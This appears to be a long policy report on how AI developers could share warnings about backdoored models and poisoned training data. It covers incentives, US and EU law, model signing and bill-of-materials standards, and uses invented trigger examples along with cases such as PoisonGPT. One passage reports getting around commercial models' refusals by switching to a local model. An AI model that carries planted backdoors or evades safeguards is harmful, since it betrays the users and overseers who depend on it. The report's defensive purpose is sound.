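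During the investigation, Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attackers' commands with commercial AI models, but the models' safety restrictions blocked much of the work, so the company switched to an open model on its own computers. Someone who asks a commercial model to examine poisoned samples or insecure code may run into the same restrictions. Using a local model also avoids sending the backdoor's trigger to another company.

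### A hub that belongs to NVIDIA

On 3 September 2026, NVIDIA agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. NVIDIA's chief executive, Huang, promised that the site would remain open to models from every developer and would not require NVIDIA chips. NVIDIA expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027. The US Justice Department has asked whether the deal would give NVIDIA control of a fundamental distribution point for AI, according to *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*, a Reuters report on NDTV based on unnamed sources.

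The analyst Charlie Dai told ITPro, before NVIDIA and Hugging Face confirmed their deal, that much of the hub's value comes from its neutrality. He thought NVIDIA had good reasons to preserve that neutrality, because wider use of open models increases demand for its chips. But he also expected that rivals might invest more in their own hubs (*Nvidia’s Hugging Face acquisition could pose a big threat to hyperscalers*). The Indian Express' *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* (2026) likewise suggests that competing chipmakers may become less willing to rely on the site.

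Reporting a backdoor to the hub would require more of this trust than downloading a model does. A company that finds a backdoor in its own open model may have to give the hub a working trigger, details of its training data and a list of affected customers weeks before the public learns of the problem. If the company competes with NVIDIA, it may prefer to remove the model quietly without telling the hub about the backdoor. Huang's promises cover which models and hardware people can use, but not who inside NVIDIA could read such a report.

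NVIDIA could keep the hub's security staff separate from its chip and model businesses, forbid them from using what they learn for anything else, and let an outside auditor check that they comply. It could also accept reports through an independent coordinator, which would pass on only what the hub needs to block a model. NVIDIA has far more money than Hugging Face to spend on testing popular models for learned backdoors, so the purchase could make the site safer if rivals still report to it. If they move to other hubs, a researcher who finds a backdoor will have to contact each one, and copies of the model will be harder to trace across hubs.

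## Why companies hold back: commercial incentives, competition law and liability

A company that finds a backdoor in its model has an incentive to withdraw the model quietly rather than warn its competitors. To warn them, it has to spend staff time on a report, admit that its product had a defect and perhaps reveal where it buys data, while the competitors get most of the benefit. Its lawyers may also worry that the warning breaks competition law or helps someone sue. A US law removes part of the legal risk, but it has lapsed twice since October 2025 and will expire again on 11 December 2026 unless Congress extends it.

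### What sharing costs and who benefits

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Six firms train AI models, and one of them discovers a poisoned dataset. Each of the other five would gain 1 from a warning, because it could remove the data without having to find it first. The firm that sent the warning would lose 3, even though the six firms together would gain 5 − 3 = 2.

If each of the six firms has one such finding and shares it, each loses 3 by sharing and gains 5 in total from the other firms' five warnings, for a net gain of 2. But a firm that keeps its finding secret while the others share gains 5.

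| Firms that share | Gain to each firm that shares | Gain to each firm that stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | – |
| 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 3 | −1 | 3 |
| 2 | −2 | 2 |
| 1 | −3 | 1 |
| 0 | – | 0 |

A firm saves 3 by not sharing, whatever the others do. Economists call this free riding. If two of the six firms stop sharing, the other four only break even. If a third stops, the remaining three lose by sharing and will probably stop too.

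Anonymous reporting or legal protection might reduce a firm's loss from issuing a warning from 3 to 2. Each firm would then gain 3 if all six shared, and the arrangement could survive with fewer participants. But a firm would still be 2 better off staying silent, so it would still have an incentive to free ride.

Firms that deal with each other for years have a better reason to cooperate. Suppose the cost is 3 again, and the other five permanently stop sharing with any firm that has held back a finding. A firm that always shares gains 2 every year, while one that holds back gains 5 once and nothing afterwards. Sharing is the better choice if the firm values a gain next year at least 60% as much as the same gain today. This threat only works if the others can tell when a firm has held back a finding, and with backdoors they usually can't, because a firm that reports nothing may have found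 nothing.

Unequal contributions cause a different problem. Suppose two firms find three poisoned datasets each and the other four find none. If the two report everything, each loses 9 by reporting and gains 3 from the other's reports, for a net loss of 6, while each of the other four gains 6. The group still gains 12 in total, as it did when every firm shared one finding, but the firms that search hardest end up worse off. They might stay in the group if the others contributed in another way, for example by testing suspicious models or paying part of the cost of the searches.

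The cost of sharing also depends on the finding. Reporting a near-miss might cost a firm only 0.5, while reporting a backdoor in a released model might cost 8. In the second case, sharing would leave the six firms with a net loss of 3, even if the warning saved their customers far more. The firms would not agree to share such warnings, however much they trusted one another, because they do not count their customers' losses. This is one of the better arguments for a legal duty to report backdoors in released models.

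Some disclosures improve a company's reputation. CNAS recounts that in November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had manipulated its model into carrying out most of an espionage campaign. Anthropic had detected the campaign through its own monitoring, so the announcement showed both that its product had been misused and that its defences had worked. A developer that finds a backdoor before release could present the discovery in the same way, but this is much harder for one that learns of the backdoor from a customer a year later.

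### Two economic models of sharing

*Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) presents a mathematical model of two firms that do not compete for customers. Each firm chooses how much to spend on security, and part of what one learns also protects the other. Sharing lets each firm reach the same level of security for less money, so each spends less. Security can end up better or worse, depending on whether the shared information makes up for the lower spending. Each firm is also tempted to use the other's information without contributing its own, unless something rewards it for sharing.

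The model implies that a developer expecting backdoor warnings from five others may cut the team that searches its own training data, a danger that the example with six firms leaves out. If all six do this, they might find fewer backdoors even if they share everything they find.

Gal-Or and Ghose (2005) added competition to the analysis in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*. In their model, two firms sell rival products and choose how much to invest in security and how much information to share before they set their prices. Better security attracts customers, but sharing can hurt a firm because news of its weaknesses can leak. Under these assumptions, firms invest more when they share more, and share more when they invest more, whereas Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn found that firms spend less when they share. Gal-Or and Ghose also conclude that sharing benefits firms more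 when they are larger or when their products are close substitutes.

Frontier developers are large, and many of their customers could switch to a rival's AI model, so the second economic model seems to predict that these developers would benefit a great deal. But that prediction depends on customers rewarding better security, and someone who buys access to an AI model can't see how well the developer searched its training data. The reward for finding backdoors is therefore probably smaller than in the economic model, unless outside auditors can show customers which developers search well. Both papers are theoretical and cover only two firms, so neither captures how hard it is to work out which member of a larger group is holding back.

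### What CISA 2015 protects

CISA 2015, the US information-sharing law, reduces the legal risk of sharing. It allows a private company to share "cyber threat indicators", which describe threats, and "defensive measures", which counter them, with another private company or the government. The companies do not need to belong to an ISAC or involve the government, so members of the Frontier Model Forum can use the law when they share qualifying information with each other.

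The permission applies "notwithstanding any other provision of law". *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026), by the Washington law firm Wiley Rein, describes this wording as critical because it assures companies that other laws will not make the sharing illegal. The company must be acting for a cybersecurity purpose, and must first remove any information not directly related to the threat that it knows to be about a specific person.

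Recipients must respect lawful restrictions that the sender places on the information. This rule gives some legal force to Traffic Light Protocol labels, which otherwise depend on good faith. If Birch had ignored Alder's label and sent the trigger to its clients, it could have lost the Act's protection for that second exchange.

The antitrust exemption covers competitors who exchange indicators or defensive measures for cybersecurity purposes, or who help each other prevent, investigate or mitigate a threat. The liability shield is narrower. It requires courts to dismiss lawsuits against companies for sharing or receiving indicators or defensive measures in accordance with the Act, but does not mention other kinds of help. If Alder lent Birch two engineers to test its model, the exemption would probably cover the arrangement, but the shield might not.

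A company that shares information with the government generally has to use the Act's DHS route to keep the liability shield. An informal call to an official at another agency may not qualify. The Act also provides safeguards related to disclosure, privilege and regulatory use, according to another law firm's summary, Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 through September 2026*. These safeguards partly address the fear that a bank could expose itself to regulators by reporting a flaw to Gold Eagle, if the report qualifies and reaches the government in the right way.

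### Applying the definitions to a backdoor report

The U.S. Code (2024) defines a cyber threat indicator as information "necessary to describe or identify" any item on a list that includes malicious reconnaissance, security vulnerabilities and methods of defeating a security control. The list ends with a general entry for other attributes of a cybersecurity threat, as long as no other law prohibits disclosing them.

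The U.S. Code (2020) defines a cybersecurity threat as an action "on or through an information system" that may result in an unauthorised effort to harm the system or the information on it, including by damaging their integrity. The definition excludes actions that the First Amendment protects as free speech and those that only break a consumer's terms of service or licence. Congress has since moved the definition to another section.

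A model's weights are information stored on the developer's computers, and an attacker who plants a backdoor damages the integrity of that information. The change seems unauthorised even if the developer chose the data and ran the training itself, just as an employee who opens an infected attachment does not authorise the malware inside it. The list of indicators also expressly covers methods of tricking legitimate users into helping an attacker defeat a security control.

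#### A malicious address

The address of a server that an intruder used to edit a model's weights is a conventional indicator. The address of a web page with poisoned text is probably one too, if the person who published it was trying to tamper with models. Its status is less clear when the publisher's intent is uncertain. Pliny published his jailbreaks openly, and a court might regard them as protected speech and so not a threat. A developer could still argue that the address counts as an indicator because it helps to describe a method of defeating a security control, and that entry on the list does not mention a "cybersecurity threat".

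#### A poisoned sample

A few samples usually help to describe how an attack works, so the five files that Alder sent to Birch would probably qualify. The word "necessary" makes it harder to justify sending a commercial dataset of 10 million examples when only 300 are poisoned. Sometimes the whole dataset may be necessary, as when an attack spreads the hidden effect across ordinary-looking examples. A lawyer would then have to decide whether the company was sharing evidence of a threat or giving a competitor valuable training data. If the samples come from customers' conversations, the company also has to remove unrelated personal information, which could destroy the pattern that makes the poison work.

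#### A trigger

Elm's trigger, "HALDEN-88", and Alder's trigger both help defeat a security control, so they fit the definition of a security vulnerability well. A trigger that only switches a model from English to German may still qualify as an indicator under the general entry if an attacker planted it, because the attacker has damaged the integrity of the weights. The definition of an indicator is therefore broader.

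The argument is weaker if the publisher planted the behaviour in its own model, since it had the right to change the weights. One would then have to show that the backdoor threatens the systems of people who use the model. If the behaviour is accidental, which is CrowdStrike's explanation for the insecure code from DeepSeek R1, there is no attacker. It could still qualify as a security vulnerability, since a vulnerability need not be intentional.

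#### A detection method

The Act protects detection methods as defensive measures. The definition includes techniques that detect a "known or suspected" threat, so Microsoft's scanner should qualify even when nobody knows whether the scanned model contains a backdoor. It is less clear whether the Act covers general research. A new way to read a model's internal states, for example, might help find backdoors but also help a competitor build a better product. Coverage is also uncertain for test models with planted backdoors, because the researchers who made them were not threatening anyone. A company would have a stronger case if it shared the test model with a detector and explained how the two work together.

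### Does existing antitrust protection cover data poisoning?

Banerjee and Aarne write that sharing information about attacks such as data poisoning is "not necessarily protected under existing antitrust safe harbors". They cite no statute or case for this. The statement is literally correct, because the Act does not mention poisoned training data and there appears to be no court decision on the question. But it could lead readers to think that developers have little protection, when the main contents of a normal backdoor report, such as addresses, hashes, a few samples and a trigger, fit the Act's definitions reasonably well.

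Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat intelligence, takes a similar view of AI threats in general. He told Roll Call (*Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026) that there is a good argument that the existing definitions cover much of what is needed for AI, but he would still like Congress to add terms for problems such as distillation attacks. Distillation may be harder to fit into the Act than poisoning, because the Act's definition of a threat excludes copying a model when the only violation is of a consumer account's terms. The three developers that reportedly exchanged information about distillation through the Forum could therefore have had weaker protection than they would have for a report on poisoned data.

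Before Congress passed the Act, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which enforce federal antitrust law, tried to reassure companies. Their 2014 *Antitrust Policy Statement on Sharing of Cybersecurity Information* concluded that properly designed sharing of threat information is unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. The agencies reasoned that such information is usually very technical and differs from the prices, costs and production plans that competitors could use to coordinate. They also cited the Justice Department's decision in 2000 not to challenge a proposed information exchange among energy companies.

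The statement supports developers that share addresses and triggers, even when the statutory exemption is in doubt. But it describes how two agencies expect to enforce the law, and it doesn't bind courts or stop private lawsuits, in which a successful plaintiff can recover three times its losses. Its reasoning also fits banks better than AI developers. A bank can report malware while revealing almost nothing about its loans to competitors, whereas an AI developer that shares technical details of its training data and methods may reveal what it competes on.

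The exemption has limits that a poorly planned response to a backdoor could exceed. The Act does not permit price-fixing, dividing up a market, boycotts, or the exchange of customer lists or plans for future competition. If Alder and Birch compared their client lists to find and warn the customers they share, they would be exchanging customer lists, which the Act does not protect. They could each contact their own customers instead, or have an outside lawyer compare the lists. If Alder tells Birch that it has to retrain a model and will postpone the release until March, it is revealing future plans that Birch does not need to know to search for the poison.

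Joint decisions are legally riskier than warnings. If the two companies learn that a supplier sold them poisoned data, each can decide to stop buying from it, but an agreement between them to stop could be an illegal boycott. Agreeing to delay any model with a suspected backdoor might also reduce competition, although the companies could argue that this protects customers. Group discussions of backdoors should therefore focus on evidence and tests, and leave commercial decisions to each company.

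DHS cannot normally exempt companies from antitrust law on its own, so Congress would have to create the safe harbour that Banerjee and Aarne want from DHS. A quicker, more modest step would be for DHS and the Justice Department to expand the guidance on sharing that the Act requires them to issue. They could add examples of a poisoned page, a sample and a trigger, and explain which details a company should leave out. The guidance would not bind courts, but it would give cautious company lawyers something to rely on.

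#### European competition law

The European Union has no general exemption like the one in CISA 2015. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements and coordinated practices that restrict competition, including some exchanges of commercially sensitive information. It allows restrictive agreements if they bring sufficient benefits, give consumers a fair share of those benefits and restrict competition no more than necessary. Companies normally have to judge for themselves whether their agreements meet these conditions.

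A warning limited to hashes and a trigger should rarely cause difficulty, because it does not reduce uncertainty about how a competitor will behave in the market. EU law also encourages this kind of exchange. The NIS2 Directive of 2022 requires member states to ensure that the organisations it covers can voluntarily share information about threats, vulnerabilities and near-misses. The EU's rules on digital security for banks also allow threat sharing, but participants are expected to respect guidelines on competition. An international group would do well to write its rules to satisfy European law too, because the American exemption may not apply in Europe.

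### The liability that remains

CISA 2015 protects a company from lawsuits over the sharing itself. If Alder passed on the name of an account that an attacker had stolen, the account's owner would have difficulty suing Alder for sharing it. But a client whose data leaked because Alder's model wrote insecure code could still sue over the code. The client's lawyers would want to know when Alder discovered the problem. The Act does not make such facts secret, and a dated report to Birch would help to establish when Alder knew.

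Recipients also worry that a warning could be used against them. Before Alder's warning, Birch could honestly say that it knew nothing about the backdoor in its older model. Afterwards, a client could ask why Birch kept selling the model for another month. The Act does not create a duty to act on a warning, but it doesn't cancel duties that Birch may have under its contracts or ordinary negligence law. A cautious lawyer might even prefer that the company not receive warnings it has no staff to investigate. A sharing group could reduce this problem by agreeing on realistic deadlines for checking a report, since a company that met them would have a better defence.

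Contracts can also stop a company from sharing. A data supplier may require its customers to keep the contents of a dataset confidential, and the Act preserves existing contractual rights. It is unclear how those rights fit with the liability shield, and a company would not want to become the test case. Developers could avoid the question in new supply contracts by adding a clause that lets them share evidence of suspected poisoning with the supplier's other customers and the authorities.

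Because of these remaining risks, legal protection reduces the cost in the illustrative example but does not eliminate it. Developers probably most fear being sued over the defective model itself, and the Act was not meant to prevent such lawsuits.

### A law that keeps expiring

Congress originally passed CISA 2015 with a ten-year term. Its protections lapsed from 1 October to 12 November 2025, during a government shutdown, and again from 31 January to 3 February 2026, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). Congress ended the first lapse with an extension to 30 January and the second with one to 30 September. A third extension, part of a temporary funding bill, moved the expiry date to 11 December, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026).

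Law firms give different accounts of how the February law affects the periods when the Act had lapsed. Wiley Rein writes that the law renewed the Act retroactively from its original expiry date, while Hunton describes only a change to the expiry date. A company that shared a backdoor trigger in late October 2025 might therefore want legal advice before relying on the Act's liability protection.

If the law expires again, companies can still share information, but new exchanges will not have its protections. The 2014 antitrust statement would remain, since it does not depend on the law. In July, industry associations warned House leaders that another lapse would also endanger the Gold Eagle clearinghouse. They wrote that the administration had made clear that Gold Eagle depends on the law's protections.

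The most promising proposal for a long extension is section 1706 of the annual defence bill, which the House passed on 22 July. The section would renew the law through 2035. According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, it would also add a legal definition of AI, update the procedures for sharing and address AI used strictly for cybersecurity. The definition would do little for backdoor reports unless Congress also made clear that poisoned training data and triggers can be threat indicators.

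Thirty-five business associations asked congressional leaders on 1 November to keep section 1706 in the final bill. The Senate had not begun debating its own version because a vote to start debate failed 50 to 46 in July. Democrats opposed it for reasons unrelated to information sharing, namely military action involving Iran and the overall level of funding.

Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the Senate's Homeland Security Committee, opposes the long extension more directly. He wants any long renewal to prohibit federal officials from pressuring social media companies to restrict speech. Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, has sponsored two bipartisan bills to extend the law for ten years and calls Paul "the impediment". Peters also accuses him of confusing the law with the agency that shares its initials. Paul has criticised that agency's past contacts with social media companies.

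The midterm elections may end this dispute, but not before the December deadline. Democrats will control both chambers in the next Congress, and Maggie Hassan is expected to lead the committee, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test*. Hassan co-sponsored the Peters bill, which would extend the law without changes. To prevent a lapse before she takes over, the current Congress would have to pass the defence bill or another short extension, and it had passed neither as of 23 November.

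On 20 November, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, published the study *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026). Several experts in the study name fragmented regulation and insufficient data sharing as key challenges, and better sharing of threat information is one of its 16 policy options. Bureaucracy Times reports that experts also told GAO that uncertainty about liability is an important reason companies are reluctant to share information about AI tools. They thought the 2015 law made AI-specific threats difficult to report because it predates generative AI.

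The study is mainly about attackers and defenders who use AI, so it is only indirect evidence about backdoors planted in models. It supports updating the definitions, but experts' views about why companies hold back do not show how much more companies would share under a better law.

Congress could also try to deal with free riding directly. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) notes that lawmakers could make sharing compulsory for some organisations, such as security companies, cloud providers or operators of critical infrastructure. In the illustrative example, a compulsory rule would stop a firm from receiving five warnings and giving none, but only if someone could find out what the firm had discovered. Congress deliberately made the 2015 system voluntary, however.

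### Whether legal protection increases sharing

GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2025) concludes that CISA 2015 "positively contributed" to the sharing of threat information between the government and others. Before the law, organisations outside the government had no readily available way to share it. The law led to automated tools, including Automated Indicator Sharing, a free scheme in which the government's server sends indicators directly to participants' security systems.

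This is decent evidence that the law created new channels, but weaker evidence that companies contributed because of the liability shield, since Congress introduced the shield, the procedures and the technology in the same period. According to the Congressional Research Service, DHS was already developing the automated scheme under other powers before the law passed.

*Critical National Security Law, CISA 2015, Set To Expire* (2025), by the law firm WilmerHale, reports that DHS shared 12 million unclassified indicators and defensive measures with private organisations in 2020, up from 300,000 in 2017. This fortyfold increase measures what the government sent out. The scheme mainly carries indicators from government agencies, so the increase is not evidence that companies became more willing to report their own problems. One developer's report about a backdoor could also be more useful than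 thousands of addresses that an attacker has already abandoned.

Later findings were much less encouraging. The DHS inspector general's 2024 review, *CISA Faces Challenges Sharing Cyber Threat Information as Required by the Cybersecurity Act of 2015*, found that the number of indicators shared through the automated scheme fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022, and that participation also declined. The inspector general attributed much of the fall in indicators to one important contributor that stopped sending data because of security concerns. The law's protections did not change in those years, so a change in liability cannot explain the decline. The review also shows how much a scheme can depend on a single contributor, which would be even more dangerous in a group of six AI developers.

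Inspectors general have repeatedly asked federal agencies what stops them from sharing information. GAO describes plans to make useful parts of secret reports easier to declassify, as well as improvements to the quality and timeliness of the data and to the process for connecting to the sharing scheme. Developers who want to exchange backdoor reports would face several of these practical problems even if the law posed no obstacle, since they have no common machine-readable format for triggers and few people who can check a report.

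The law lapsed for six weeks in 2025, and Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* reported that the effect on sharing appeared to be limited. The Congressional Research Service had warned that without explicit authorisation, the exchange of information among private companies and the market for cybersecurity services "may collapse", but neither did during the lapse. Daniel told Roll Call in October 2026 that he had not seen "too much change" in the absence of a long-term extension.

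A short lapse is a poor test of what would happen if the law expired permanently. Many companies probably expected Congress to restore it, and established groups such as Daniel's already had agreements, technical systems and personal relationships in place. Daniel also noticed fewer alerts from CISA, but he attributed this to lower staffing and funding. If he is right, the drop is weak evidence of the liability rules' effect.

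He did think the uncertainty might have discouraged organisations from starting to share or from sharing more. For backdoors, this matters more than his general impression of little change, because lawyers for the Forum's planned exchanges with outsiders, or for the government's AI-ISAC, would be writing new agreements under a law that might expire within weeks. A renewal through 2035 would remove that reason for delay, but it would not make a developer more willing to tell its competitors that it had sold a backdoored model.

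## Common practices: provenance, signing and security standards

A company can do a good deal to guard against backdoors without disclosing anything to its competitors. It can sign its model files, record where its training data came from and require two people to approve important changes. But other companies benefit from the signatures and records only if they can read and check them, so the industry needs common formats.

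### How a practice becomes common

A common practice usually starts as a working group's draft. Companies try it, a standards body may adopt it, and large buyers may eventually require it from their suppliers. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues, 2025) describes most of this process for the AI bill of materials, a list of the models, datasets and other components in an AI system. Rajbahadur and Gallaba's group extended SPDX, an existing format for listing the components of ordinary software.

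The group formed in 2021 and met online every week. By May 2024 it had held 82 meetings with 92 participants, although only 20 had attended more than six times. It considered 103 possible fields and kept 36. It put adoption ahead of completeness, so it made only a few fields compulsory, choosing ones that real projects could probably fill in. In May 2023 it began a year of public consultation and accepted 16 of 20 proposed changes. The fields came out in April 2024 as part of SPDX 3.0.

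A large multinational software company then spent four months comparing the fields with its own paperwork. The fields covered everything on its internal ethics and legal checklists, and 60% of the contents of its model cards, the documents that describe a model to its users. For models from other companies, software could fill in 40% of the fields automatically. The company was testing whether the format suited its paperwork, and did not try to trace a poisoned dataset with it.

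Formal approval of a standard can take much longer than a company would want to wait for a defence against a new attack. It usually takes 18 to 48 months at the engineering body IEEE and 24 to 36 months at the international standards body ISO, according to Rajbahadur and colleagues. A working group that publishes before formal approval, as this one did, lets companies start earlier and correct mistakes while the text is easier to change.

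Buyers have only begun to ask for bills of materials that cover AI. In May 2026, the G7 (2026) published minimum elements for them. Italy's and Germany's cybersecurity agencies led the work, according to *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026) by ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency. The law firm Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) notes that the guidance is voluntary but could help companies meet some duties under the EU's AI Act.

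In July, CISA and agencies from several other countries issued *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), which covers all software, including AI. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on minimum elements for a software bill of materials* (2026) advises organisations buying software to request an SBOM. Australia's version, from ASD's ACSC (2026), adds that AI systems may need further fields. The guidance doesn't oblige suppliers to provide an SBOM, but a buyer such as a bank or government department can require one by writing it into the contract and refusing to buy without it.

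### Who writes the standards

The Coalition for Secure AI works under OASIS, the body that publishes STIX. Contributors to its 2025 paper on signing came from companies including Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and IBM, and an Anthropic employee helps lead the coalition's technical committee. The paper recommends a format from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group that works on the security of freely available software. OpenSSF released version 1.0 of its signing software in April 2025 (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, 2025) and later published the format as OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS).

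OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common software flaws, maintains CycloneDX, the main alternative to SPDX. It also offers a free tool that produces a bill of materials for any public model on Hugging Face.

In its July 2024 guidance on developing generative AI securely, NIST recommends checking training data for signs of poisoning and tampering before using it. NIST also runs a consortium of more than 200 companies, universities and other organisations that contributes to its work on AI measurement and guidelines. Companies can choose whether to follow the resulting guidelines.

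ETSI, a European standards organisation, published baseline security requirements for AI in April 2025 and has since turned them into a European standard. Under these requirements, which are based on a voluntary British government code, developers should publish hashes of the model components they release.

In May 2025, the NSA, CISA and the FBI issued guidance on AI data security with agencies from Britain, Australia and New Zealand. It advises organisations to record the origin of their data in a signed log that permits additions but no changes, and to use hashes to check that the data has not been altered. This is probably the government guidance most directly relevant to poisoned data, but it is voluntary.

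These documents overlap a good deal, so a company can more easily satisfy several at once. They deal mostly with keeping files and records intact. None provides a reliable test for backdoors, because researchers have not found one that works across models.

### Signing a model

A signature on a model lets users check who released it and whether anyone has changed it since. Suppose Elm, the invented publisher of the fraud-screening model, wants to sign it as the Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) recommends.

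1. Elm's software calculates a hash of every file in the model, including its settings as well as its weights. It can split a very large file into portions and hash each one.
2. The software puts the hashes into a list, called a manifest, with a fixed layout so that the same files always produce the same list.
3. Elm signs the manifest. It can use a private key that it keeps for years, or a certificate that expires soon after use. One signature covers all the files.
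4. The software saves the signature in a separate file, together with the information needed to check it. If Elm uses Sigstore, a free signing service, a public log also records the signature, so Elm can look for signatures that somebody else has made in its name.
5. Before the bank loads the model, its software checks that the signature is valid and belongs to Elm. It then calculates the hashes again from the files on its own disk and compares them with the manifest. If any file that it needs doesn't match, it refuses to load the model.

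The Coalition advises checking once after the download and again just before loading, because someone could change the files in between. It also recommends that model hubs check signatures when publishers upload their models.

After the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a publisher's signature would have let users confirm that a model was unchanged without relying on the hub's own investigation. The Coalition claims that signing "completely" eliminates the risk of a malicious or compromised hub altering a model, but this is true only if users insist on a signature. Otherwise, the hub could replace the weights and remove the signature, and people who load unsigned models would be fooled. A hub could also offer an old version that the publisher had withdrawn because of a backdoor, since that version's signature would still be valid. Users therefore need a rule against unsigned models and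 an up-to-date list of withdrawn ones.

Users also need to know whose signature to expect. The company that uploaded PoisonGPT under the name "EleuterAI" could have signed it under that name, and the signature would have been valid. The command in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* requires users to enter the identity they expect, which helps only if they got the correct identity from a source they trust.

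#### A model poisoned before signing

Elm doesn't know that its model learned the "HALDEN-88" backdoor from a poisoned dataset. It hashes the finished files, signs the manifest and uploads everything. The bank downloads the model and finds that the signature is Elm's and every hash matches. The software loads the backdoored model because the files are the ones Elm intended to release.

Something similar happened to ordinary software in the SolarWinds attack, which came to light in 2020. Intruders inserted malicious code into an update while SolarWinds was building it. The company then signed the infected update, and thousands of customers installed it. The Coalition cites the attack as an example of leaked signing keys, but it is better known for the compromised build.

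Elm can narrow this gap by also signing the model as soon as training ends. It can then detect whether an insider changed the weights before publication. But Elm may have good reasons to change them, such as compressing the model, so someone must record each approved step and sign the result. Signatures can't reveal a backdoor that was already in the weights when training ended.

The Coalition's format could also carry signed claims about a model, such as which data went into it or how it scored on a test. Users would decide which publishers to believe and stop trusting any that made a false claim. This works reasonably well for test scores, because others can rerun the tests, but less well for a claim that a model contains no backdoor, because the publisher may be mistaken or may lie without ever being caught.

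A signature becomes more useful once someone has found the backdoor. It shows exactly which version Elm released, so Elm cannot plausibly claim that an impostor altered the files. If the people who fine-tune Elm's model sign their versions and name Elm's as the parent, those versions can be traced and their users warned. But many models on hubs do not even name a parent.

#### How many models have signatures

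NVIDIA says in the Coalition's paper that every NVIDIA model published in its own catalogue, NGC, has carried an OMS signature since March 2025. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) reports that Google's Kaggle has also integrated the format. HiddenLayer, which helps lead the signing project, says more cautiously that both sites are "actively adopting" it.

These reports come from organisations that built or promote the format, and they concern publishers. There appear to be no figures on how many users check a signature before loading a model, and signing protects only those who do. Both catalogues are also much smaller than Hugging Face. NVIDIA could make signing more common if it completes its purchase of Hugging Face and adds signing to the normal upload process there.

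### Records of where data came from

Provenance records help a developer identify which of its models learned from a poisoned source. For web data, Banerjee and Aarne propose recording a stable address and the time of collection. For synthetic data, they propose recording which model wrote each example, because a model can pass a hidden trait to another model built on the same base model. They also recommend logging every filter and change applied to the data.

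That log would have helped Birch in the earlier invented example, where Alder's hashes matched nothing in Birch's training data because Birch's software had reformatted the files. If the log had listed each original hash beside the hash of the reformatted file, Birch could have matched them in seconds. It would still have needed to search for the altered copies in the second repository, because their hashes were different from the start.

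Hashes also protect datasets that consist of lists of web addresses. If the person who compiles the list records a hash of each page, a developer that downloads the pages later can reject any that have changed. This would exclude poisoned content that an attacker had since put on an expired domain they bought. But it would also exclude pages whose owners had only corrected a spelling mistake or changed an advertisement, so the developer would lose some harmless data.

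In most cases the developer keeps the records and is the only one to check them. It can confirm that a stored file matches its hash, but it usually has to take a supplier's word for how the supplier obtained the data. For example, a supplier might scrape code from public repositories and record it as the work of its own programmers. If the developer is later warned about one of those repositories, it searches its records for the address, finds nothing and wrongly concludes that its models are safe. A missing entry has the same effect, although a careful developer can notice the gap.

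Banerjee and Aarne want more research into how suppliers could prove where their data came from. Until suppliers can do this, a developer could ask for the raw files behind a random sample of examples and try to find them at the addresses the supplier gave. This check would expose a supplier that invents most of its records, but would probably miss one that has mislabelled a single batch.

Even a complete and accurate provenance record does not show that the data is safe. For example, Alder's records correctly listed the public repository that the poisoned files in its training data came from.

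### Bills of materials for models

When Cedar found the poisoned financial dataset in the earlier example, the bank had no way of knowing that Elm had trained its fraud model on that dataset. The bank could have learned this from a bill of materials, which records part of what a developer knows about a model's origins in a form that customers' software can search.

SPDX has one set of fields for a model's version, licence, training and known limitations, and another for a dataset's source, supplier, collection and preparation. According to Rajbahadur and colleagues, companies often prefer SPDX for tracking licences and provenance, and CycloneDX for managing vulnerabilities and automating security checks. Dealing with a backdoor involves both kinds of work, so a company whose suppliers use different formats needs software that can read both. SPDX 3.0 has no explicit way to record who took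 part in testing a model, which a customer would want to know if the publisher claimed to have looked for backdoors.

The best evidence on how much these bills would contain comes from Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*. They ran OWASP's tool on Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads and analysed the resulting 97,940 bills. The tool scores each bill out of 100 by how many fields are filled in. The average was 54, and no bill scored above 68.7.

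| Information in the bill | Share of models |
|---|---|
| Name, version and other identifying details | 100% |
| Licence | 73% |
| Datasets | 39% |
| Technical limitations | 17% |
| Assessment of safety risks | 10% |
| A meaningful description of the model | 0.2% |

Nearly every bill had a description, but almost all of these were placeholders and only 211 were meaningful. The missing dataset names matter more for backdoors. If 1,000 of these models had been trained on a poisoned dataset and their bills named datasets at the average rate, a search of the bills would find at most about 390 of them. It would probably find fewer, because a bill can name one dataset and omit another.

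These figures show what publishers disclose on their pages, not how many produce bills of materials themselves. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that some of the gaps may also come from the tool, which left several fields, including the one for training information, empty for every model. Publishers might supply more information if a large customer asked for it.

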